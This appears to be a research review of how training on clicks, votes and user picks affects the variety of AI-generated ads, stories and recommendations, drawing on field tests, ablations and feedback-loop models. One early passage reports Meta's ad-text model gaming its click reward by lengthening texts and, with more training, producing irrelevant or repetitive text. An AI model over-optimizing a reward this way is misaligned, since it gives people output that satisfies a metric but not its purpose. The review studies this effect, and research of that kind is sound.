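Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. The advertiser types some text, the model suggests alternatives, and the advertiser can run up to five versions. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the model behind this tool on clicks and tested it on real campaigns.

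Advertisers had already been testing several human-written texts with the same picture, title and target audience, so the researchers could attribute a difference in clicks to the words. They made about 7 million preference pairs from these tests, in which the preferred text had the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views).

The resulting reward model picked the right text in only about 57% of new pairs. Some of the errors must come from chance variation in the clicks. The researchers required at least 2,000 views per text, and at that minimum a text with a true click-through rate of 3.3% would beat one with a true rate of 3.0% only about 71% of the time. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses such records more fully by training a language model on the numbers of clicks and views, so that a headline test with many clicks counts for more than one with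 few.

A weak reward model can still be useful, because random errors partly cancel out over millions of pairs, but consistent errors remain. Meta's model drifted towards long texts until the researchers added a length penalty. With further training, it still over-optimized for the reward, and its text became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers chose an earlier version using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements.

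In the ten-week field test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the click-trained model or one that had only imitated good examples. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is wide, from under 1% to about 13%.

Advertisers with the click-trained model also ran more versions of their ads, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8. The researchers take this as a sign that the advertisers liked the suggestions. But Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving it more versions to choose from.

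Even so, this is strong evidence that a popularity metric can be a usable target, because the test measured real behaviour and the comparison model had the same training apart from the clicks. It helps that clicks are close to what advertisers want, though advertisers mostly want sales. The researchers used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal, so a text that attracts curious people who don't intend to buy would still earn a high reward.

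The study didn't measure whether the ads became more alike. The researchers leave the variety of ads across the platform and a possible trade-off between performance and creativity to future work. They trained the model only on past human-written ads, so the test can't show what would happen if the model learned from clicks on its own output.

### Later systems that reward clicks and variety

Two Chinese platforms have since deployed writing models trained with rewards for both clicks and variety. Xiaohongshu, a social network also known as RedNote, uses one to write ad headlines. *Beyond Quality* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised click-through rates by 1.4%. The model writes several headlines at once, and its reward is the average of five scores, including predicted clicks, faithfulness to the ad and variety.

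The researchers also retrained the model with each score removed in turn. Without the variety score, the headlines covered 49% of a list of 16 styles instead of 63%. Without the click score, they covered 47% and overlapped more in wording. This suggests that rewarding clicks made the model's headlines more varied, but differences of this size may be largely due to chance in a single training run. Coverage also fell by seven points without the score that only checks whether the output is in the right file format.

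Baidu's system, deployed on a platform with more than 100 million daily users, writes headlines for a news-style feed. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained to write the single best headline settles on generic phrasing that suits average tastes. The paper's model, trained with a reward model built from 8 million click-based pairs, instead writes a set of headlines, and separate software chooses one for each reader. The system shows new headlines to some readers for a trial period, so a headline doesn't lose merely because nobody saw it.

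Baidu's variety score is easy to satisfy. The fewer characters that appear in every headline in the set, the higher the score. A set would get the maximum score if one headline had no characters in common with the rest, even if all the others were identical. The reward also includes a bonus for departing from the original title, which may discourage some of this.

Click-through rates rose by 2.57%. This increase combines the effects of the writing model and the selection software, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of variety. Time spent reading also rose, by 0.87%, which suggests that the extra clicks didn't lead readers to disappointing articles. Baidu's reward penalizes headlines that misstate the article. Without that penalty, training on clicks would encourage headlines that promise more than the article contains.

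## How alike AI-written and AI-assisted stories are

When a request leaves the subject open, current language models tend to write the same few stories. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five wordings of the request "Write a story". Just over half of the stories mention a lighthouse, and 26.5% have a character called Elias. Of all the stories, 88.3% contain at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, "lighthouse", and seven occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

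A more specific request leaves less room for lighthouses, though Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

### Looking for the source of the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno searched for the 11 words in the training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose training data are public. They searched both the web text from which it first learned to predict words and its post-training data. Post-training covers everything developers do after that first stage, usually supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning.

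| Source | "Elias" per million words | "Elara" per million words | "lighthouse" per million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four models' stories | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |
| Published novels, 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's web data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or on the web, but still far rarer than in the models' output. Only about 4% of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that neither body of data contains enough of these stories to explain how often the models write them. The study did not establish the source of the pattern, though some later papers cite it as having done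 so.

Preference training could close the gap even if voters don't strongly prefer these stories. If a model starts out using one of the 11 words in 4% of its stories, a score advantage of 0.52 would raise that to 88% under the reweighting formula with β = 0.1. A story with that advantage would win only 63% of votes. Nobody has measured whether lighthouse stories have such an advantage. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answer in each preference pair, so we can't tell from their figures whether these stories win more often than they lose. Counting the rejected answers too would be an easy way to check.

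The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Many of the post-training stories answer specific requests, including some for fan fiction about cartoons and video games, which come with their own characters. The lighthouse share could be well above 4% among answers to a request as vague as "Write a story". Hamilton and Mimno found the lighthouse stories concentrated in generic fiction, although they didn't dominate any topic there.

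They suggest that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the data, and that Elias is what remains. They present this as speculation and leave testing it to others. If they are right, the cause has more to do with a company's content rules than with popularity.

### Banning the favourite names

Removing the name Elias doesn't solve the problem of repeated names. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and tried several ways of prompting for more varied names. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model had chosen evenly among 14 names.

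When the researchers gave the models a list of banned names, the models repeatedly used other names instead. The names also became less natural, with the share found in civil registers falling by more than half. A different method worked much better, reducing the chance of a match to 0.4%. The model wrote each story with placeholders and then proposed several sets of names, and software that counted names across all the stories favoured the sets with less-used names.

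The counter helps because a model handles each request separately and has no record of naming the last forty keepers Elias. The ban's failure also suggests that deleting the lighthouse stories from the training data might only make another setting the most common, although this study tested prompts, not training data.

### Likeness between companies' models

Hamilton and Mimno found the same words in all four companies' stories. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap on a larger scale, with 25 models and 100 open-ended requests, many of them for creative writing. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

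These similarity scores need the same caution as the scores within a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72 if they respond to the same request. The lowest scores between models are therefore about what two unrelated ideas would produce, and only the higher ones are evidence of convergence. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models. If the models were completely distinct, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were indistinguishable, the answers would come from about 22. By this measure, the models overlap but still differ considerably.

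Neither group has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the original study's metaphors for time and found that 90% used a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might do so nearly as often. The researchers collected human answers in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected that most were AI-written. The lighthouse study is more convincing on this point because novels provide an imperfect human baseline.

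Popularity alone also doesn't easily explain why different companies' models write similar stories. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI and Google don't train on votes from each other's users. Story elements that both companies' models often use must therefore come from something the companies have in common, such as public datasets, text written by one another's models, or raters with similar tastes. Only the raters' tastes involve popularity directly.

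### Fiction before and after post-training

A better way to look for the cause is to compare versions of one model saved at different stages of training. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, using 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story off partway through, had each version continue it, and compared the continuations with the human author's own text.

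They measured three kinds of variation. For themes, they calculated how far the meaning moves from each sentence to the next, and how uneven those steps are. A writer who lingers on a kitchen for a page and then jumps ten years scores high on unevenness. For emotion, software labelled each sentence. For style, they measured how much the continuations differ from one another in manner, whatever their subject. The results for *The New Yorker* were:

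| Measure | Human author | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The themes in the finished model's stories shift about as much per sentence as those in a human writer's, but the shifts are more regular. Neutral narration replaces conflict and surprise, while sadness and warmth stay fairly stable after the first stage of post-training.

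The untuned model's stories had more than twice as much conflict as the human stories and six times as much variation in style, so they were a poor standard for good fiction, and some of the lost variety was excess. Skobelev and colleagues found the same problem with computer programs. Before they fine-tuned four models on human-written programs, one model's programs resembled each other 26% less than the human solutions did, and another's 64% more. In Li and colleagues' experiment, though, post-training reduced variety below the human level on every measure where the untuned model had been too varied.

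The share of sentences with conflict or surprise fell most for *The New Yorker*, from 41% in the human continuations to about 20% in the finished model's. It fell by 6 or 7 percentage points for the other two collections. The continuations of all three ended up nearly indistinguishable in style. The model moved away from the one collection that professional editors had worked on, which Li and colleagues treat as evidence against the idea that it had simply learned to cut melodrama as a magazine editor would.

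The first step of the comparison changes both the training and the prompt, so it can't isolate the effect of training. The untuned model saw only the opening of the story, while the later versions were also told to continue it. The researchers also didn't ask readers whether the continuations felt flat. They did check three other model families, from Alibaba, Meta and Google, and found less conflict and surprise after post-training in every family and every collection.

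### Which stage reduces variety

In Li and colleagues' results, the stage at which most variation was lost depends on the measure. Variation in style across different stories fell from 6.0 times the human level to 0.84 times after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 0.49 times after DPO, so most of the loss came before any preference training. The researchers also had the model continue each opening five times. Variation among those five continuations fell by only 17% in fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced it to about 40% of its starting level. By this second measure, which is closer to what a user sees on pressing "try again", more of the loss came from training on preference pairs.

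The stage at which variety falls also depends on the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three versions of a smaller OLMo 3 model on 15 tasks, from summaries to short stories. Think, which reasons before it answers, learned from examples written by two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. The third version skipped fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards for things like correct mathematics and working code. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

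| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO accounts for about a third of Instruct's loss of variety and very little of Think's. For the poems in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, its share was a little under a third. These shares don't measure how much DPO would narrow a model on its own. Think had so little variety left after fine-tuning that DPO could hardly remove more, and both versions ended with about the same amount. Instruct's fine-tuning began from the already narrowed Think model, and its broader examples restored some of the lost variety.

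On story prompts, the original model's 16 attempts were as varied as about seven completely different stories. For both Think and Instruct, the figure was 2.6. Their vocabulary became more varied, however, so a measure based on word counts would have shown an increase in variety. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the original's more than 97% of the time. The version trained only by reinforcement learning kept its variety, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons. Much of the lost variety may therefore have been in stories that few people would want. However, the judge compared only two stories at a time, one from each model, so it could not detect repetition across a model's stories.

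### Why this doesn't isolate popularity

Most of OLMo 3's preference pairs came from delta learning, a method that treats a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's. Some of Instruct's pairs came from comparisons judged by a GPT model. Because the pairs aren't audience votes, the DPO column doesn't directly show the effect of popular taste. Human taste can still have an indirect influence, because developers had trained some of those models on people's preferences.

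A fall in variety after post-training has many possible causes. Fine-tuning on another model's writing can pass on that model's habits. Content rules can exclude whole genres, and DPO can favour whatever distinguishes a strong model from a weak one. Li and colleagues say their design shows where the change occurs, but not which data or rewards produced it.

To isolate the effect of popularity, a researcher could train two copies of a fine-tuned model on the same large set of story pairs for the same number of steps. One copy would train on readers' votes, and the other on winners chosen at random. If the first copy's stories became more alike than the second's, the cause would be the votes rather than the extra training.

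That still wouldn't show that *popular* taste was the problem, since any consistent taste might narrow the range of stories a model writes. A third copy could train on the same pairs, with winners chosen by professional writers, for example. Researchers would then give all three copies the same vague prompts and compare their stories with a baseline of stories people wrote for those prompts, under supervision so that they couldn't use chatbots.

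None of these studies ran that experiment. The closest is Chung and colleagues' work with Reddit upvotes, in which DPO on the votes left variety unchanged or reduced it, compared with imitation alone. That work used real audience choices but didn't include a copy trained on coin tosses or one trained on someone else's taste. There is strong evidence that post-training makes fiction more uniform, but little evidence that audience votes are a large part of the reason, and in OLMo 3 most of the narrowing has other sources.

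### Writers who take ideas from AI

Patterns in a model's writing matter more if they spread to stories people write themselves. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing about the groups.

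Access to one idea raised ratings of novelty by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Ratings of usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable the story seemed, rose by 3.7% with one idea and 9.0% with five. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a word test of creativity, and those who had scored high gained little.

The assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose from about 90.0 by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 with five. They describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9%, but those are percentages of the 8.1-point range among the unassisted stories. Similarity itself rose by about 1%, a real but small effect that a reader would probably need many stories to notice. No model learned from the stories' ratings, but a website that ranked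 the stories by them would have promoted the more similar group.

The assisted stories were probably more alike because writers anchored on GPT-4's ideas, which resembled one another. Assisted stories were about 5% closer to those ideas than unassisted ones were. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, therefore repeated the experiment with more varied ideas. They had a model invent ten characters with different backgrounds and tastes and write 30 plots as each of them. Stories by people who saw one of these plots had an average similarity of 90.1, and stories by people who saw up to five had an average of 90.2, compared with 90.6 for people working alone.

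With only 97 stories, the study could easily have missed a small effect. But the reported p-values imply that an increase of more than about 0.6 points is unlikely in either group, so the results conflict with the original finding. It's less clear that the characters caused the difference between the studies, because no group received ordinary ideas and the plots came from a newer model than the original study's.

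Other experiments mostly find, as Doshi and Hauser did, that AI help reduces variety. A meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), combined six experiments with 1,017 participants and put the reduction at 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33), or 0.66 without one outlying study. The six experiments came from only four studies, and their results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular tool.

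How people divide the work with the AI seems to explain some of the differences. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) had people write stories of three to five sentences around three given words. Variety fell most when the AI wrote the whole story and the person copied it. When the AI supplied ideas and the person wrote the story, variety ended up only slightly lower than when people worked alone. Using five models and a range of characters instead of one model preserved more variety in most arrangements.

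Nguyen and colleagues also give a formula for what happens as more people adopt a tool. If a share x of writers use it, the average distance between two stories is

(1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B

where H is the average distance between two unassisted stories, A between two assisted stories, and B between one of each. Suppose H is 0.6, A is 0.4 and B is 0.7. With no adoption the average is 0.60. It rises to 0.625 when a quarter of writers use the tool, because their stories differ from everyone else's, then returns to 0.60 at half and falls to 0.40 when everybody uses it. Several of the study's measured curves did peak at partial adoption. The researchers produced these curves by mixing stories from separate groups, so they don't capture writers influencing one another or deciding for themselves whether to use the tool.

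The model's training seems to matter here as well. The review *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which essays that people wrote with a post-trained model were less varied than essays written with an untuned one. Both sets of essays were written with AI help, so that help alone can't explain the difference. As with OLMo, though, the comparison covers all of post-training, not only training on people's preferences.

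*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) reports the strongest contrary result, from an experiment with repeated rounds of story writing. The stories from a network of only AI writers were the most varied at first but became steadily less so. Those from a mixed network of people and AIs started out less varied, about level with those from a network of only people, but ended as the most varied of the three. The other experiments here stopped after one round, and stopping this one then would have put the AI network first.

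## Models of feedback between generators, audiences and recommender systems

Most of the experiments on preference training and AI-assisted writing stopped after one round, whereas developers repeatedly release a model, collect users' choices and train another. A slight preference could therefore grow with each release. Few people outside the companies can follow a commercial generator through several generations, so the evidence on repeated training comes mostly from mathematics, simulations and small experiments. Recommender systems have a similar loop, because they learn from plays that their own recommendations helped to cause, and researchers have studied parts of that loop with real listeners.

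### Training on what users pick

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the long-run effects of curated retraining, in which each new model trains on the outputs users selected from the previous model. In the paper's setup, a generator produces K outputs for each request and a user picks one. The probability that the user picks a given output is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all K scores. With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. This kind of retraining does not require building a reward model or keeping the rejected outputs.

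Suppose a song generator makes ballads and dance tracks equally often and returns two songs per request. Listeners who get one of each pick the ballad 60% of the time. If ballads make up a share p of the output, both songs are ballads with probability p², and there is one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of ballads among the picks, and so in the next model's output, is

p′ = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

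The share of ballads rises from 50% to 55% in the first round, and reaches 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. Listeners' tastes haven't changed, and two in five would still pick the dance track, but they are rarely offered one.

The share of ballads grows faster when each request returns more options. With four options, as on Midjourney, ballads would reach 96% of the output after ten rounds, and with a very large number they would reach 98%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, when the number of options is very large, t rounds of curated retraining give the same mix as preference training with β = 1/t. Ten rounds therefore match a β of 0.1, the setting that cut waltzes from 25% of the output to 0.4% in the earlier three-style example. A developer who only trains a model to imitate popular outputs can eventually lose as much variety as one who uses preference training with a weak KL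 penalty.

They also prove that the average reward climbs towards the highest level the first model could reach, while the variation in reward disappears. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to that variation, so progress slows as the outputs become equally appealing. Different styles can survive if they tie exactly for the top score. A ballad and a waltz that tied, for example, would both remain in their original proportions. But exact ties must be rare, and a real model learns from a limited sample, so it could lose one of two tied styles by chance.

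The researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on 2,500 of them. Software selected the 2,500, favouring pictures that a classifier rated as likely airplanes, and within ten rounds the output had collapsed to airplanes. In a second test, the software favoured any picture that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the class. The classes still became unequal in number, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some than for others. A score for clean sound could cause the same problem in a music system by favouring solo piano over distorted guitar.

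### Mixing in reference data

The simplest protection is reference data, a fixed body of works that the developer mixes into every round. If half of each round's data is a fixed set with equal numbers of ballads and dance tracks, the update becomes

p′ = 0.25 + 0.5 × (p + 0.2p(1 − p))

and ballads settle near 55%. Smaller amounts also prevent a complete takeover, because they put some dance tracks back each time.

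| Reference data in each round | Final share of ballads |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 50% | 55% |

Ferbach and colleagues repeated their second test with real photographs as two thirds of the data. The classes stayed roughly equal, and the average score still rose before levelling off. So reference data can preserve variety without cancelling all the benefit of users' choices.

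However, the reference data must stay varied. A developer who collects works from the web for each new model will collect more and more generated ones. Ferbach and colleagues point out that LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images used to train generators, already contains generated images. Another public dataset, JourneyDB, consists of pictures that Midjourney users picked from sets of four to enlarge. Anyone who trains on it is doing a round of curated retraining, perhaps without intending to.

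Suno says it trained v6 from scratch on licensed music, so a style that had vanished from the previous model's output could return through the recordings, although preference training might remove it again. The range of styles would narrow much more slowly from one model to the next than in the worked example, if at all.

### When tastes change too

These calculations assume that users' tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models tastes that drift towards what users are shown. It describes each work by a list of features, and users' taste by a set of weights on those features. After every round of retraining, the weights move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

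The style that users prefer wins from any starting share if tastes are fixed, but if tastes drift, a head start can matter more than that preference. Suppose that listeners again pick ballads over dance tracks 60% of the time, but that ballads begin at only 10% of the output. With fixed tastes, ballads pass 50% in the twelfth round and eventually take over. The result changes if tastes move a tenth of the way towards the current output in each round, and if listeners who heard only one style would eventually pick it 73% of the time. Ballads then climb to about 15% by the fifth round, but by that point listeners have heard so many dance tracks that they slightly prefer them, and ballads decline towards zero.

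Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, this kind of system has many possible end states. Any single work can become the only one the generator makes and the one users come to prefer. This happens to a work with a large enough early lead, as long as no other work has identical features. With enough reference data, the system has only one end state, which it reaches from any starting point.

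The proof holds only if reference data makes up more than five sixths of each round's data, even when users choose almost at random, and the required share rises as their choices become more decisive. At the settings used in the researchers' main experiment, users' picks could make up less than a ten-billionth of the data. The experiment was stable with 10%, so the requirement is far stricter than necessary.

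That experiment also used CIFAR-10, with simulated users. When their initial preference was for airplanes only, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When it was for cats, cats came to dominate the output. With 90% reference data, all ten classes stayed close to their original shares in both cases.

The simulation is a weak test of drifting tastes, because its users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the output each round. A fixed preference for airplanes would have produced much the same takeover. Varying the rate of drift mainly changed how quickly preferences moved.

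A further test is more useful to developers because it shows that the choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. The aim was to keep four classes above 8% each. When an even mix of all ten classes made up half the data, all four fell just below 8%. A mix that favoured those four met the target with only a third of the data. A music developer who wanted to protect waltzes could add more of them than their natural share.

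There is some evidence that exposure changes real listeners' tastes. For 12 weeks, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) gave 110 people in southern Europe daily recommendations of electronic music, a genre they neither knew well nor particularly liked. The results suggest that varied recommendations can make people more open to such a genre. This supports the assumption that people come to like what they hear, but here the drift broadened their taste, so the direction of drift may depend on what the system plays.

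Wei and colleagues' main model doesn't account for people getting tired of things. Samsun Knight describes an economic model of recommendation in which popular content generates the data used to justify making more of it, until audiences tire of it. He compares this to "Marvel fatigue", noting that 2025 was the first year since 2011 in which no superhero film earned more than $700 million worldwide. The film figures are only an illustration, since many other things affect ticket sales. In his model, a somewhat less accurate recommender system can leave listeners better off in the long run, because its mistakes introduce them to things they like but would never otherwise have found.

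### Two audiences taking turns

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that retraining a generator on outputs that users pick can preserve variety without reference data, if the picks come from audiences with different tastes. In its model, each pick follows the first audience's taste with probability q and the second's otherwise. If the tastes are distinct enough and users choose from a large number of outputs, the generator keeps making both audiences' favourites. The first audience's favourites end up as a share of the output close to q.

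The large number of outputs matters, because real products usually offer two or four. Suppose that one audience prefers ballads and the other prefers dance tracks, equally strongly. Working through the model for this case gives the share of picks that the smaller audience must exceed for its style to survive:

| Strength of each audience's preference | Two options | Four options | Very many options |
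|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| 90/10 | 50% | 30% | 10% |

With two options, the smaller audience always loses because it makes less than half of the picks, so taking turns is no different from pooling everybody's votes. With four options, a rare style has a better chance. A single ballad among three dance tracks would win 75% of the time when strong ballad fans choose and 4% of the time when strong dance fans choose. If the audiences are equally large, the ballad would win 39% of the time on average, and it needs only 25% to hold its share.

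Suno returns two songs per request, so training it on picks that alternate between jazz fans and pop fans would not be enough to preserve the smaller group's style. Preserving it would require reference data, more options per request, or separate models for the two groups.

Falahati and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment shows how much the balance between audiences matters. The table converts their measure of variety into an effective number of classes. Ten would mean that the model produced images of all ten classes equally often.

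| Simulated audiences | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, making 30% and 70% of picks | 1.0 |
| Two, making 40% and 60% of picks | 2.2 |
| Two, making 50% each | 3.0 |
| Five, making 20% each | 5.4 |

A minority that made 30% of the picks had almost no lasting effect on variety. The researchers also trained the small language model GPT-2 for two audiences that wanted texts of different lengths, and it kept a wider spread of lengths when the targets were further apart. In a simpler simulation, audiences with similar tastes ended up with a compromise between their favourites. A generator might therefore keep both opera and techno but merge two kinds of techno into one.

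### Recommender systems that learn from their own effects

A recommender system can make people's choices more alike by changing which works they come across. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes who chose from ranked lists, with ten new items added each round. They tested systems that ranked items by overall popularity, by their attributes, by friends' choices or by patterns in all users' choices.

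The researchers compared each user's choices with those of the user the system considered most similar. Some overlap is expected between people with similar tastes, so the baseline was an ideal system that knew exactly what everyone liked. When the researchers trained each system only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained in every round on all the choices so far, including those influenced by earlier recommendations, overlap kept growing. Users didn't enjoy their choices more as a result, and those who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose choices had converged most.

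A possible remedy is to give less weight to choices that the recommendations made likely, similar to correcting for position bias in click data. In a preliminary test, this weighting reduced homogeneity and increased users' enjoyment. The researchers also suggest that recommendations could affect what companies produce, which would connect this loop to the supply of new works.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found in simulation that recommender systems can make customers' purchases more or less alike, depending on the algorithm. It used the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate two years of shopping with monthly retraining, and varied how often customers followed the recommendations, from never to always. The average overlap between two customers' purchases rose by up to 110% with a system called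 LightGCN and fell by as much as 33% with another called NeuMF.

The difference came from how strongly each system favoured popular items. LightGCN eventually recommended only the 20 most popular kinds of product. NeuMF increased sales across the whole range and was also the most accurate system in the study, so accuracy didn't require narrow recommendations in this case.

With every recommender system, each customer's purchases became more evenly spread across products, while in most cases total sales became more concentrated. A person who used to buy only tea might now buy tea and vitamins, but so would everyone else. Similarly, each listener could discover new artists while the audience as a whole concentrated on fewer artists.

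These figures depend on how the simulated customers shop without recommendations. Two fifths of the products they considered were already best-sellers, so the baseline was a fairly popularity-driven market. Chaney and colleagues used an ideal system as their baseline, which is partly why their results look worse for recommender systems in general.

Newer recommender systems often generate a code for the item they recommend instead of scoring every item separately. These "generative recommenders" select existing works rather than create new ones. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, tested two of them and two older systems over 15 rounds of retraining, with language models simulating the shoppers. Among almost 5,000 simulated buyers of office products, the average overlap between two users' recommendations ended at 0.06 and 0.11 for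 the generative systems and 0.14 and 0.22 for the older ones. Among about 19,000 simulated toy buyers, one of the generative systems again had the lowest overlap, but the other had the highest.

Language models are questionable substitutes for shoppers in a study of sameness, especially when a single model simulates all of them with settings that remove randomness from its choices. The simulated shoppers did have different purchase histories, and every recommender system served the same shoppers, so the comparison between systems is more reliable than the absolute levels of sameness.

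A test on real reading records was less encouraging. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (Ishihara, 2026) trained a language model on about 20 million browsing sessions from Nikkei, a Japanese news service, to write the title of the article a reader would open next. Given 193,815 different starting articles, the model produced only 20,689 distinct titles, whereas the articles that readers most often opened after each one had 101,026. The model wrote one slightly garbled title 25,840 times.

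Ishihara attributes this concentration to popular titles appearing more often in the training data, so that the model memorizes them and produces them in unrelated contexts. Part of the concentration must also come from the test, which always took the model's most probable continuation. When Ishihara trained on data in which no target title appeared twice, the number of distinct titles nearly doubled, but correct predictions fell from 2,461 to 81. That version also had only about a hundredth as much training data, which could account for much of the lost accuracy. Neither version learned from readers' responses to its own suggestions, so the experiment covers only one pass through the feedback loop.

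### What happened on Spotify

The best-known study of real listening, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), predates the wide availability of music generators. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. They measured variety by how close each person's songs were to that person's average song, using embeddings based on which songs appear together in playlists. Music that people chose for themselves was typically much more varied than music from radio stations and personalized or curated playlists. People whose listening became more varied over time also tended to move away from recommendations.

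Anderson and colleagues report an association between recommendations and less varied listening, but they don't claim to have shown that recommendations narrow people's taste. Listeners may turn to a radio station when they want an hour of the same kind of music, and people whose interests are broadening may search more. They also found that, among people who played similar amounts of music, those with varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify. The company therefore has a commercial reason to care about variety, although it's unclear whether making someone's listening more varied would make them stay.

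A randomized experiment gives better evidence about cause, though it involved podcasts. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, one group saw podcasts chosen to match their music listening, and the other saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, it reduced the variety of categories per person by 11.5% but increased variety across people by 6.0%.

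Personalization made listeners' choices less alike, the opposite of what people who worry about uniform taste would expect. The fall in variety per person is harder to interpret, because personalization led more people to try podcasts. Newcomers who tried only one or two would lower the average even if nobody else's listening had changed. The study also compared personalized recommendations with a list of popular podcasts, so it doesn't show what people would have chosen without recommendations.

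Two other studies of music also provide evidence against a general trend toward sameness. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that people who joined Spotify listened to a wider range of music, which by itself would make any two listeners more likely to have something in common. After adjusting for this, it found that joining Spotify made people's listening less alike, and that the effect grew over time. *Follow the guides* (2021) tracked about 9,000 streaming users for a year and found that recommendations could be associated with more or less varied listening, depending on the user and on whether an algorithm or an editor had made the selection.

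None of these studies tested repeated retraining, which caused the problems in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. A streaming service could test it by repeatedly retraining one recommender system on all plays and another only on plays from randomly chosen recommendations, then comparing their listeners after a year.

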